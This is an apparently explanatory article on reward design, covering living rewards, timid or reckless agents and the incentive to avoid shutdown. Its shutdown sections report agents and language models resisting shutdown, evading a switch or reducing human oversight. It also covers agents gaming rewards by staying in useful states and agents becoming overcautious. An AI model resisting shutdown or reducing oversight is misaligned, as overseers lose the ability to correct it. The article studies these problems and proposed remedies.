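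The main drawback of rewarding only right answers is that the model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong answers and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first mistake came about a third of the way through. On 30 contest problems, they also let the model continue from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts. The model then solved eight problems it had failed 32 times in a row, although the continuations also gave it many more attempts.

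One method uses a process reward model only to find the first mistake. A right answer earns a reward of 1. A wrong answer that starts with correct steps earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1, given at the last correct step before the first mistake. This reward is the same whether there are two correct steps or twenty, so the total doesn't grow with the number of steps.

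## Does a bonus for safe states make agents too cautious?

A robot that earns 1 for every step at its dock has a reason to stay there, even in a task that never ends. The proof that a constant reward changes nothing doesn't apply, because the robot gets this bonus at some steps and not at others. If the bonus is c, a policy's return becomes

G′ = G + cD

where D is the discounted number of steps the robot spends at the dock. With γ at 0.99, D can be anything from 0 for a robot that is never there to 100 for one that never leaves.

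### The cost of a short trip

Suppose the robot can leave the dock for five steps and collect a reward B when it returns. With a bonus of 1 per step, the trip costs it

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

The reward also comes five steps later, so it is worth only 0.951B at the start. The robot should therefore go only if B is more than 4.9/0.951, or about 5.15. For a trip of n steps, the condition is

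B > c(1 − γⁿ)/[γⁿ(1 − γ)]

| Length of trip | Smallest reward that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5.15 |
| 20 steps | 22.3 |
| 50 steps | 65.3 |
| 100 steps | 173 |

The required reward rises faster than the length of the trip, because on a longer trip the robot misses more bonuses and gets the reward later. If all errands earn the same reward, the robot may do only those near its dock.

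### A bonus inside or a penalty outside

The designer could instead subtract 1 for every step away from the dock. A bonus of 1 for every step at the dock is the same as this penalty plus 1 on every step. The two therefore have the same best policy in a task that never ends, but can lead to very different behavior if the episode can end. The table gives the smallest reward that makes the five-step trip worthwhile.

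| When the robot collects the reward | Bonus of 1 inside | Penalty of 1 outside |
|---|---|---|
| The task continues | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| The episode ends | 105 | 5.15 |

The gap arises because resting earns 1 per step with the bonus but 0 with the penalty.

The penalty can instead make the robot give up when it is far from safety. Suppose it is 50 steps from the dock and can end the episode by toppling over. Walking back incurs about 39 in penalties, so toppling is better unless the designer penalizes it separately. With the bonus, walking back leads to future rewards worth about 61, while toppling brings no reward.

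Both rewards depend on how long the robot is outside, regardless of how dangerous it is there, so they can favor a short, dangerous route over a long, safe one. Suppose the robot earns 30 for bringing an item back. The safe route takes 20 steps, while the dangerous route takes five steps but ends in a fall 20% of the time. After a fall, the item is lost and someone immediately returns the robot to its dock.

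| Route | Value without a bonus | Gain over resting, with a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, no risk | 24.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 steps, 20% chance of a fall | 22.8 | 17.9 |

The bonus changes the robot's best choice from the safe route to the dangerous one, because the dangerous route gets it back to the dock sooner. If a fall ended the episode, the robot would also risk losing all its later bonuses, and the dangerous route would be worse than resting. So a bonus for safe states can make an agent more reckless or more timid, depending on what happens after an accident.

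### Rewarding a state that is only useful

A robot charges at its dock so it can work later. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a reward function treats a means like charging as a goal in itself.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. At each step there, it has a small chance ε of reaching a useful state, where the reward is −1. From the useful state, it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward M. After the goal, it returns to the common state. The task never ends, and the designer wants the highest average reward per step.

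Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly gives the useful state a reward of M/20, which is 5.

| What the agent does | Average mistaken reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the goal | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stays in the useful state | 5 | −1 |

Under the mistaken reward, the agent's best policy is to stay in the useful state forever. This policy earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average of any policy.

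A much smaller mistake would be enough to make staying the best policy. The reward for the useful state only has to be above εM/(1 + ε), which is about 0.99 here, or 1% of the reward for the goal. This is close to the stalling threshold, (1 − γ)G, with ε in place of 1 − γ. The example has no discounting and no ending, but the long wait after each visit to the goal has a similar effect.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for these three states. They consider rewards that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning the agent's prospects from there. However small the share of value, the agent gets −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 2% is enough to cause this.

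They identify two conditions that make a task vulnerable:

- The agent can't often visit the states with high rewards.
- It can often visit other states that have good prospects but yield much less reward than average.

A task that ends on success fully meets the first condition, since the agent can reach the goal only once. A dock meets the second if the robot does no useful work there. However, the theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work.

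The mistake can come from people's judgments as well as from a designer's choice. Someone comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends in a promising position. The usual method for learning a reward assumes that people judge only what happens during the clip, so it gives a high reward to the promising position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons of single moves, the learned reward can equal the value of each state, apart from a constant. In their example, the agent gets the worst possible result even if M is slightly above 1.

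Ibarz and colleagues used a reward learned from human feedback to train an agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as the agent moved up the ladder, and the agent could collect reward at the top indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It might begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute, then gradually increase the time. If the system gets a reward for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, it may keep repeating the one-minute exercise.

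Potential-based shaping with the same values would remove the incentive to stay in a promising state.

### An incentive that levels off

A designer who still wants to reward safety can limit how much the agent gains from being safer. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) does this with an algorithm called IP3O. Other penalty methods often act only once the agent exceeds its cost limit, which can make training unstable near that limit. IP3O also gives the agent an incentive to stay below it.

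Hazra and colleagues warn that too large an incentive to avoid risk can stop an agent from doing its task. In their example, a robot has to reach a rock on the other side of a pond. The shortest route runs close to the water, and the robot may slip in. If the robot gains too much by avoiding risk, it never reaches the rock.

IP3O minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the agent is doing. Let x be the expected cost minus the limit. The algorithm adds η times the following term to the loss:

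x, if x is zero or more

α(e^(x/α) − 1), if x is negative

The number η sets the overall strength of the term, and α sets the largest possible incentive. The table shows the term before it is multiplied by η, for a limit of 25 and an α of 0.5. Positive numbers are penalties and negative ones are incentives.

| Expected cost | Added term |
|---|---|
| 27 | 2 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 24 | −0.43 |
| 20 | −0.50 |
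| 0 | −0.50 |

An agent whose cost stays 1 below the limit already gets 86% of the largest possible incentive. Reducing its cost from 20 to 0 adds almost nothing to that incentive, so the agent has little reason to stop working just to be safer.

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on three sets of simulated tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and a different α for each set.

| Tasks | α | Result |
|---|---|---|
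| Running without going too fast | 0.5 | Kept to the limit with good rewards, though some methods that broke it earned more on two robots |
| Reaching goals or buttons while avoiding hazards | 0.1 | Earned high rewards but often exceeded the limit |
| Circling, gathering and reaching tasks within boundaries | 1.0 | Kept closest to the limit overall, with slightly lower rewards |

Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 in two of the running tasks raised rewards but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 did little to improve safety. In a separate test with simulated cars at an intersection and in a parking lot, IP3O earned about as much reward as two other methods. The incentive therefore didn't make the agents idle, but it somewhat reduced performance in the tasks where they were most careful.

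Hazra and colleagues present a proof that the incentive leaves the solution of the constrained problem unchanged if η is large enough. A simple counterexample shows that this isn't true in general. If each extra unit of cost brings the agent 1 extra unit of reward, the best policy within the limit has a cost of exactly 25. But with α at 0.5 and η at 20, as in the running tasks, the agent does better under the new loss by stopping at a cost of about 23.5. With α at 1, it stops at about 22. In their supplement, Hazra and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive limits the best reward the agent can reach.

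### Agents that become timid without a bonus

Bad experiences early in training can also make an agent too cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a small grid that represents an island. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal. If it enters the water, it gets a large penalty and the episode ends.

An agent trained with DQN, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, soon stopped exploring. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near its starting point until the 100-step limit. The early penalties had lowered its value estimates for all squares, even those far from the water, so it couldn't tell dangerous squares from safe ones.

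Mani and colleagues then gave the agent one more input, the distance to the nearest water. With this input, the agent gave low values to squares beside the water and higher values to squares farther away, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The rewards were the same in both cases, and the new policy earned more than moving back and forth, so the agent without the extra input had stopped learning before it found a better policy.

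A second experiment used a simulated hand with 24 joints that had to turn a pen to a target position without dropping it. As the researchers tightened the limit on drops, the hand dropped the pen less often but got worse at the task. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop per hundred episodes, it didn't move at all. Mani and colleagues call this a local optimum. It probably is, but they don't show that any policy could turn the pen within such a strict limit, and if none can, holding still may be the best the hand can do.

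Outside a simple grid, the designer usually can't supply the exact distance to danger. Mani and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to predict it from the agent's recent experience. After each episode, they label every state with the number of steps the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state, or with a fixed maximum, such as 40 or 80 steps, if it didn't reach one. For a new state, the network predicts how likely each number of steps is. The agent gets these predictions as extra inputs, while the reward and the safety limit stay the same.

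They added this network to four algorithms and tested each on four tasks. Average performance and average safety both improved in all 16 combinations, though some differences were small. The table shows the results for one algorithm, CPO.

| Task | Performance without the network | Performance with it | Change in accidents or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen (score) | 4,154 | 7,176 | −28% |
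| Driving in traffic (success rate) | 9% | 47% | −26% |
| Reaching a goal (score) | 6.3 | 11.6 | −7% |
| Pressing buttons (score) | 0.9 | 2.2 | −7% |

The results varied considerably between training runs, especially in the driving task. But on average the agents both became bolder and had fewer accidents, which suggests that some of their earlier caution had not made them safer.

Mani and colleagues also tried resetting the agent during training so that it would forget its early penalties. This caused many more failures on the island without much improvement in performance. In their own method, the network may mark the start of a long one-way track as safe because the danger it leads to is many steps away. When the researchers gave safety more weight, agents with the network had fewer accidents but still performed worse, although the tradeoff was better than before.

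### Caution toward anything new

The researchers in the island experiment wanted their agent to explore, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, deliberately discourage theirs from exploring on its own because they worry about agents earning high rewards in ways nobody intended. A new strategy is risky because the agent may mispredict the outcome and because the reward may no longer match what people want.

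The agent exists only as a mathematical design. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates these weights as it learns. The true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers environments in which a reward can be as low as −L, where L is large.

Suppose its usual behavior earns 0.9 per step. A new plan can earn at most 1, but the agent thinks there is a probability p that the plan will lead to −L at every step from then on. The average reward it expects from the plan is at most

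(1 − p) × 1 − pL = 1 − (L + 1)p

An agent that is already doing well has little to gain from a risky plan and a lot to lose, much like a well-paid employee thinking of quitting. If the agent thought that rewards couldn't fall below 0, it might accept a risk of up to 10%. If rewards can fall to -999 (L = 999), it should reject the plan when the risk is above 0.01%.

Experience can't easily remove this fear. Suppose the agent has never left its building. Everything it has seen is equally consistent with a world where leaving is harmless and one where the first exit leads to a reward of −L forever. The agent gives the second world more weight if the event that triggers the disaster is easy to describe, as "leaving the building for the first time" is.

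The high rewards matter because the agent compares them with outcomes it has never seen. Sun and colleagues described a similar effect, in which low starting estimates make untried actions look bad.

An agent this cautious might never learn anything useful on its own, so Ebtekar and Cohen give it one or more mentors. A mentor is a trusted person or program that can take control, and it does so in two situations:

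- The best average reward the agent expects falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, a 0.2% risk of permanent disaster is enough.
- The agent reaches a randomly chosen time for exploration. These times become less frequent as training goes on.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. The number of steps on which it does noticeably worse grows only a little faster than T^(2/3), where T is the total number of steps. Reaching that point may take a very long time. Under the schedule in the proof, with γ at 0.99, mentors would still control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about 4% around the trillionth.

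They also prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given event before a mentor has caused it. The required L is at least

2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes the event, and C is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required L. A larger L also weakens the guarantee on performance, since the largest terms in that bound grow with at least the square of L.

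Ebtekar and Cohen count the agent's caution as a benefit because nobody has to list every possible disaster in advance. The mentors don't have to recognize every disaster either, as long as they never cause one. When the agent is too cautious to act, it doesn't have to stall, because a mentor acts in its place.

The design has serious drawbacks. No computer can run the exact agent, and nobody has tested an approximation. The agent treats good and bad surprises alike, so it may avoid a harmless new method or fail to achieve something its mentors can't. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without the same caution, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

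### When caution is the aim

Whether an agent is too cautious depends on how bad an accident would be for the designer. Suppose a robot's errand is worth 5 and has a 1% chance of ending in a fall, in which case the robot brings nothing back. The expected benefit is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the errand is worthwhile unless the harm from a fall is more than 495 on the same scale. If the robot might fall on a person, it probably shouldn't go.

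The bonus at the dock discourages safe errands as well as dangerous ones. With a bonus of 1 per step, the robot should refuse a five-step errand worth 5 even when it can't fall. Designers can test whether the robot stays at the dock because of the danger by removing the danger in simulation, retraining the robot, and checking whether it still stays.

Whether the hand that wouldn't move was too cautious also depends on what it was holding. If the pen were a vial of something dangerous, holding still might be right until the hand could turn it reliably. For an ordinary pen, a limit of one drop per hundred episodes is too strict during training, and Mani and colleagues used a looser limit of 0.1 in their main experiments.

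Often, though, nobody knows the risk well enough to do this calculation. Morrill, Sieusahai and colleagues point out in *Learning to be cautious* that designers generally can't anticipate every situation an agent may face, and want agents to learn for themselves when to be careful. Caution then makes most sense where a mistake would be permanent and waiting does little harm, and less sense where delay is dangerous, as when a car stops in the middle of a motorway because it has never seen that stretch of road.

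## Does a living reward give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown?

When an operator switches a robot off, the robot loses its living reward and any other reward it might have earned. Suppose the living reward is 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Running forever has a discounted return of 100, and shutdown has a return of 0. If the operator switches the robot off with a probability of 1% at each step, its expected return is about 50. Disabling the switch would raise that to 100, so the robot should disable it unless doing so loses more than about 50 in reward.

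If the robot gets −1 per step instead, running forever is worth −100, and it should press the switch itself. Whatever the task, a future with only positive rewards is worth more than 0, and one with only negative rewards is worth less. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward therefore turns an agent that avoids shutdown into one that seeks it, just as penalties can teach a walking robot to fall over.

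An agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a living reward. If the operator switches off the robot with the box before it reaches the shelf, the robot loses the reward for shelving the box. A living reward adds to that loss and gives the robot a reason to stay on even when it has no work left.

### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for an idealized agent that, like Ebtekar and Cohen's cautious agent, exists only as a mathematical design. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent receives no observations or rewards and takes no actions.

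The probabilities the agent assigns to its next observation don't have to add up to 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin and colleagues treat the missing 0.03 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes reward, dying is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0.

An agent that knows how its environment works never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once if its rewards are never negative and it has some way to earn more than 0. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 down to −1 to 0 is enough to switch the agent from the first behavior to the second. These results cover only certain death, so an agent with positive rewards may still accept a small risk of shutdown for a large enough gain.

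Another problem for an agent that has to learn about its environment is that it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it first considers a 10% risk of death per step and no risk at all equally likely. If it survives 20 steps, it should lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 11%. Martin and colleagues show that their learning agent's estimate of the risk on the path it actually follows shrinks toward zero, even if the true risk doesn't. The agent may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as pressing its off switch, would kill it.

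Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. A system with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way.

### The threat of being stopped

An agent that collects nothing after shutdown also escapes any later losses. This can make it reckless, according to Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*. They study agents whose budget rises and falls with their rewards. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop and doesn't have to cover any remaining loss.

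One of their examples is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the total falls to zero, the user ends the conversation. The assistant can choose between three replies:

- A vague request for more detail always leaves the user neutral.
- A moderate answer satisfies the user 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them dissatisfied.
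- A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95% of the time and otherwise leaves them very dissatisfied.

Suppose the budget is 10, so the assistant can lose at most 10. The third column below gives Jarne Ornia and colleagues' result for the last round of the conversation. The fourth column extends the example by assuming the assistant will earn another 200 if the conversation continues.

| Reply | Expected effect on the user | Value to the assistant, last round | Value to the assistant, with 200 still to earn |
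|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 201 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 | 188 |
| Very detailed answer | 4.5 | 9 | 199 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, but the assistant has an incentive to avoid it in two cases. In the last round, it does better to gamble on the detailed answer, because it bears only a tenth of the worst possible loss. When it has a lot left to earn, it does better to ask a vague question to keep the conversation going. A living reward would make continuing more valuable and so strengthen this incentive to stall.

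These numbers come from a calculation, so they show what the assistant should do to maximize its reward, not what a real language model does.

### Most rewards favor staying on

The argument so far depends on shutdown being worth 0. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) drop that assumption in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, the off state has its own reward, which can be higher or lower than the other states' rewards. They ask how often staying on is still the best policy.

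Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states: off, room A or room B. It maximizes its long-run average reward per step. The rewards are 1, 3 and 5, and there are six ways to assign them to the three states. The off state has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, staying on is optimal in 99% of the assignments.

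Even without a living reward, the agent here usually does better by staying on, because it can choose among several rooms and has no further choice once it is off. The table shows what happens if the designer adds a constant to the rewards for the two rooms but not to the reward for the off state.

| Constant per step while on | Assignments in which staying on is best |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0 of 6 |
| −3 | 2 of 6 |
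| 0 | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | 6 of 6 |

So a living reward can strengthen a tendency that already exists, and a penalty per step can reverse it.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize average reward. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. If the agent can reach another state where it can stay forever, at least as many rearrangements make it best to end up outside the off state as in it. Since the agent can't leave the off state, it has to avoid entering it to end up elsewhere. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, even if they have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

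Another theorem holds for every discount factor, but it requires a stricter kind of symmetry. The options that follow one action must include a copy of all the options that follow another, differing only in the names of the states. Real environments rarely meet this condition exactly.

"Most reward functions" here means most rearrangements, each counted equally. Designers don't pick rewards at random, and a designer who wants a robot to switch off after work can give the off state a high reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage agents to seek power. Their proofs also assume that the environment is finite, that the agent can fully observe it, and that the agent has found the best policy.

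### Agents with no preference for a longer run

A designer could try to make shutdown exactly as valuable to the agent as staying on by giving it, at shutdown, whatever reward it would otherwise have received. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that such an agent acts as if shutdown were impossible, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working. They also reject rewards that make an agent prefer shutdown, because it might misbehave to get switched off.

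One proposal is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The agent should prefer a four-step run that earns 2 to a four-step run that earns 1, but have no preference between a four-step run and an eight-step run, whatever each earns. Under this proposal, an agent counts as preferring an option if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

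In the main example, an agent moves around a small grid for four steps. If it enters a certain square, it gets four more steps. The best coin it can reach in four steps is worth 2, and the best in eight steps is worth 3. An agent with an ordinary reward learns to get the extra steps and collect the coin worth 3.

Thornley and colleagues instead have the agent repeat the grid many times and reduce its reward when it keeps choosing the same length. On run i, a coin worth c earns

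λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, λ is between 0 and 1, and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. Dividing by m makes the best short run and the best long run equally valuable before the discount.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short length in three of the first four runs. On the fifth run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. Over a series of 64 runs, an agent that always chooses the same length and collects the best coin earns about 19, while one that picks between the lengths at random with equal probability earns about 67.

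Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible in a run of that length. The agent can't alternate between lengths because it can't tell which run it is on or what it chose before.

Dividing by m would also remove the incentive a living reward gives an agent to avoid shutdown. With a living reward of 1 per step and nothing else to earn, a four-step run yields 4 and an eight-step run yields 8, but both become 1 after the division. The living reward only adds the same amount to every run of a given length.

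Ten agents trained with each kind of reward, for 131,072 runs per agent. "Neutrality" is 0 if the agent always chooses the same run length and 1 if it chooses the two lengths equally often. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Discounted for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

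The two kinds of agent learned to collect coins about equally fast, but the usefulness score doesn't count the coins an agent gives up by choosing a short run. An agent that chooses a short run worth 2 half the time and a long run worth 3 the other half averages 2.5, while one that always chooses the long run gets 3. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that always took the 3 would prefer longer runs.

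Designers may not know the value of m. In another grid, Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and gave one coin a value of 1 and the other a value between 0.1 and 10. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, so agents still chose each length at least about 11% of the time.

An agent that chooses randomly between run lengths wouldn't necessarily resist shutdown at random. In practice, an agent can rarely choose the length of its run directly and can only change the odds of each length. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent with no preference between lengths wouldn't give anything up to change those odds, just as someone who is happy to decide by flipping a coin wouldn't give anything up to bias it. The argument also assumes that resisting shutdown always requires giving something up. They describe it as plausible but still somewhat speculative.

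### Tests on new grids and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training carries over to new situations. They used two common algorithms to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested the networks on 200 others.

| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.747 | 0.742 |
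| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The agents with the discounted reward were more useful than the others on the new grids, but less useful on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the discounted-reward agents from memorizing the training grids.

They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the task. They then offered the trained models a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. A model trained with the ordinary reward did this in 91% of cases, and one trained with the discounted reward did it in 47%. The second rate is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so that model may have learned to choose at random.

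A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, in which a model can give something up to make an early shutdown less likely. The table gives an invented example of this choice.

| Choice | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | Score of 4 (50% chance) | Score of 10 (50% chance) | 7 |
| Pay to delay it | Score of 3 (10% chance) | Score of 9 (90% chance) | 8.4 |

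Delaying shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length, so a model with no preference between lengths should not delay it. After training, the average probability of delaying shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. The models had learned more than to choose at random, which would have moved both probabilities toward 0.5.

They still gave the costly option a substantial probability. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score in runs of every length. The team concedes that the training wouldn't by itself stop an agent from creating other agents if that helped it at every length.

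Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The experiments on grids and short prompts can't show whether this is true, because they don't measure how well agents with these solutions perform on long, realistic tasks.

### A trained model may not pursue its reward

All these arguments describe what an agent should do to maximize its reward. But training uses reward to adjust a model's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The model doesn't have to represent the reward or try to get more of it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has himself argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. The paper leaves open whether the most advanced current models represent shutdown as undesirable.

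This objection matters less if the agent could interfere with its off switch during training. Agents that blocked the switch would have collected more living reward, so training would have reinforced blocking it, whether or not the agent had any wish to survive. If the agent never encountered an off switch during training, the living reward never reinforced resisting one, and the agent's response to its first off switch depends on how its habits carry over to the new situation.

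Even when the off switch is present in training, whether an agent learns to resist shutdown depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Thornley and colleagues cite an experiment by Leike and colleagues that trained agents in the same grid with an off switch. Agents trained with A2C learned to resist shutdown, while those trained with Rainbow allowed it.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to extend the power-seeking argument to agents that have learned a goal of their own. They consider all the goals that fit the agent's training, then give the agent a new choice between shutdown and staying on. If a goal favors shutdown, swapping the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent could keep revisiting produces a goal that favors staying on. There may be many such states to swap with, so goals that favor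 staying on can greatly outnumber those that favor shutdown. To conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown, we also have to assume that training is about equally likely to produce any of these goals. A living reward during training could make some of them much more likely than others.

The objection also weakens the proposed remedies, because if a positive living reward doesn't necessarily make an agent want to stay on, a negative one may not make it accept shutdown. Thornley and colleagues accept that their own training might not carry over to new situations, though they expect neutrality about length to carry over more easily than a complicated goal because it is simpler.

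Language models can resist shutdown in tests that offer no living reward. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found a way to continue between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered that rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind also told three models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting.

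Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish a task and shutdown would have interrupted it. The strong effect of clearer instructions fits that explanation better than it fits a general drive to survive. But the experiments didn't vary the training rewards, so they can't show whether a living reward would have made the models resist more.
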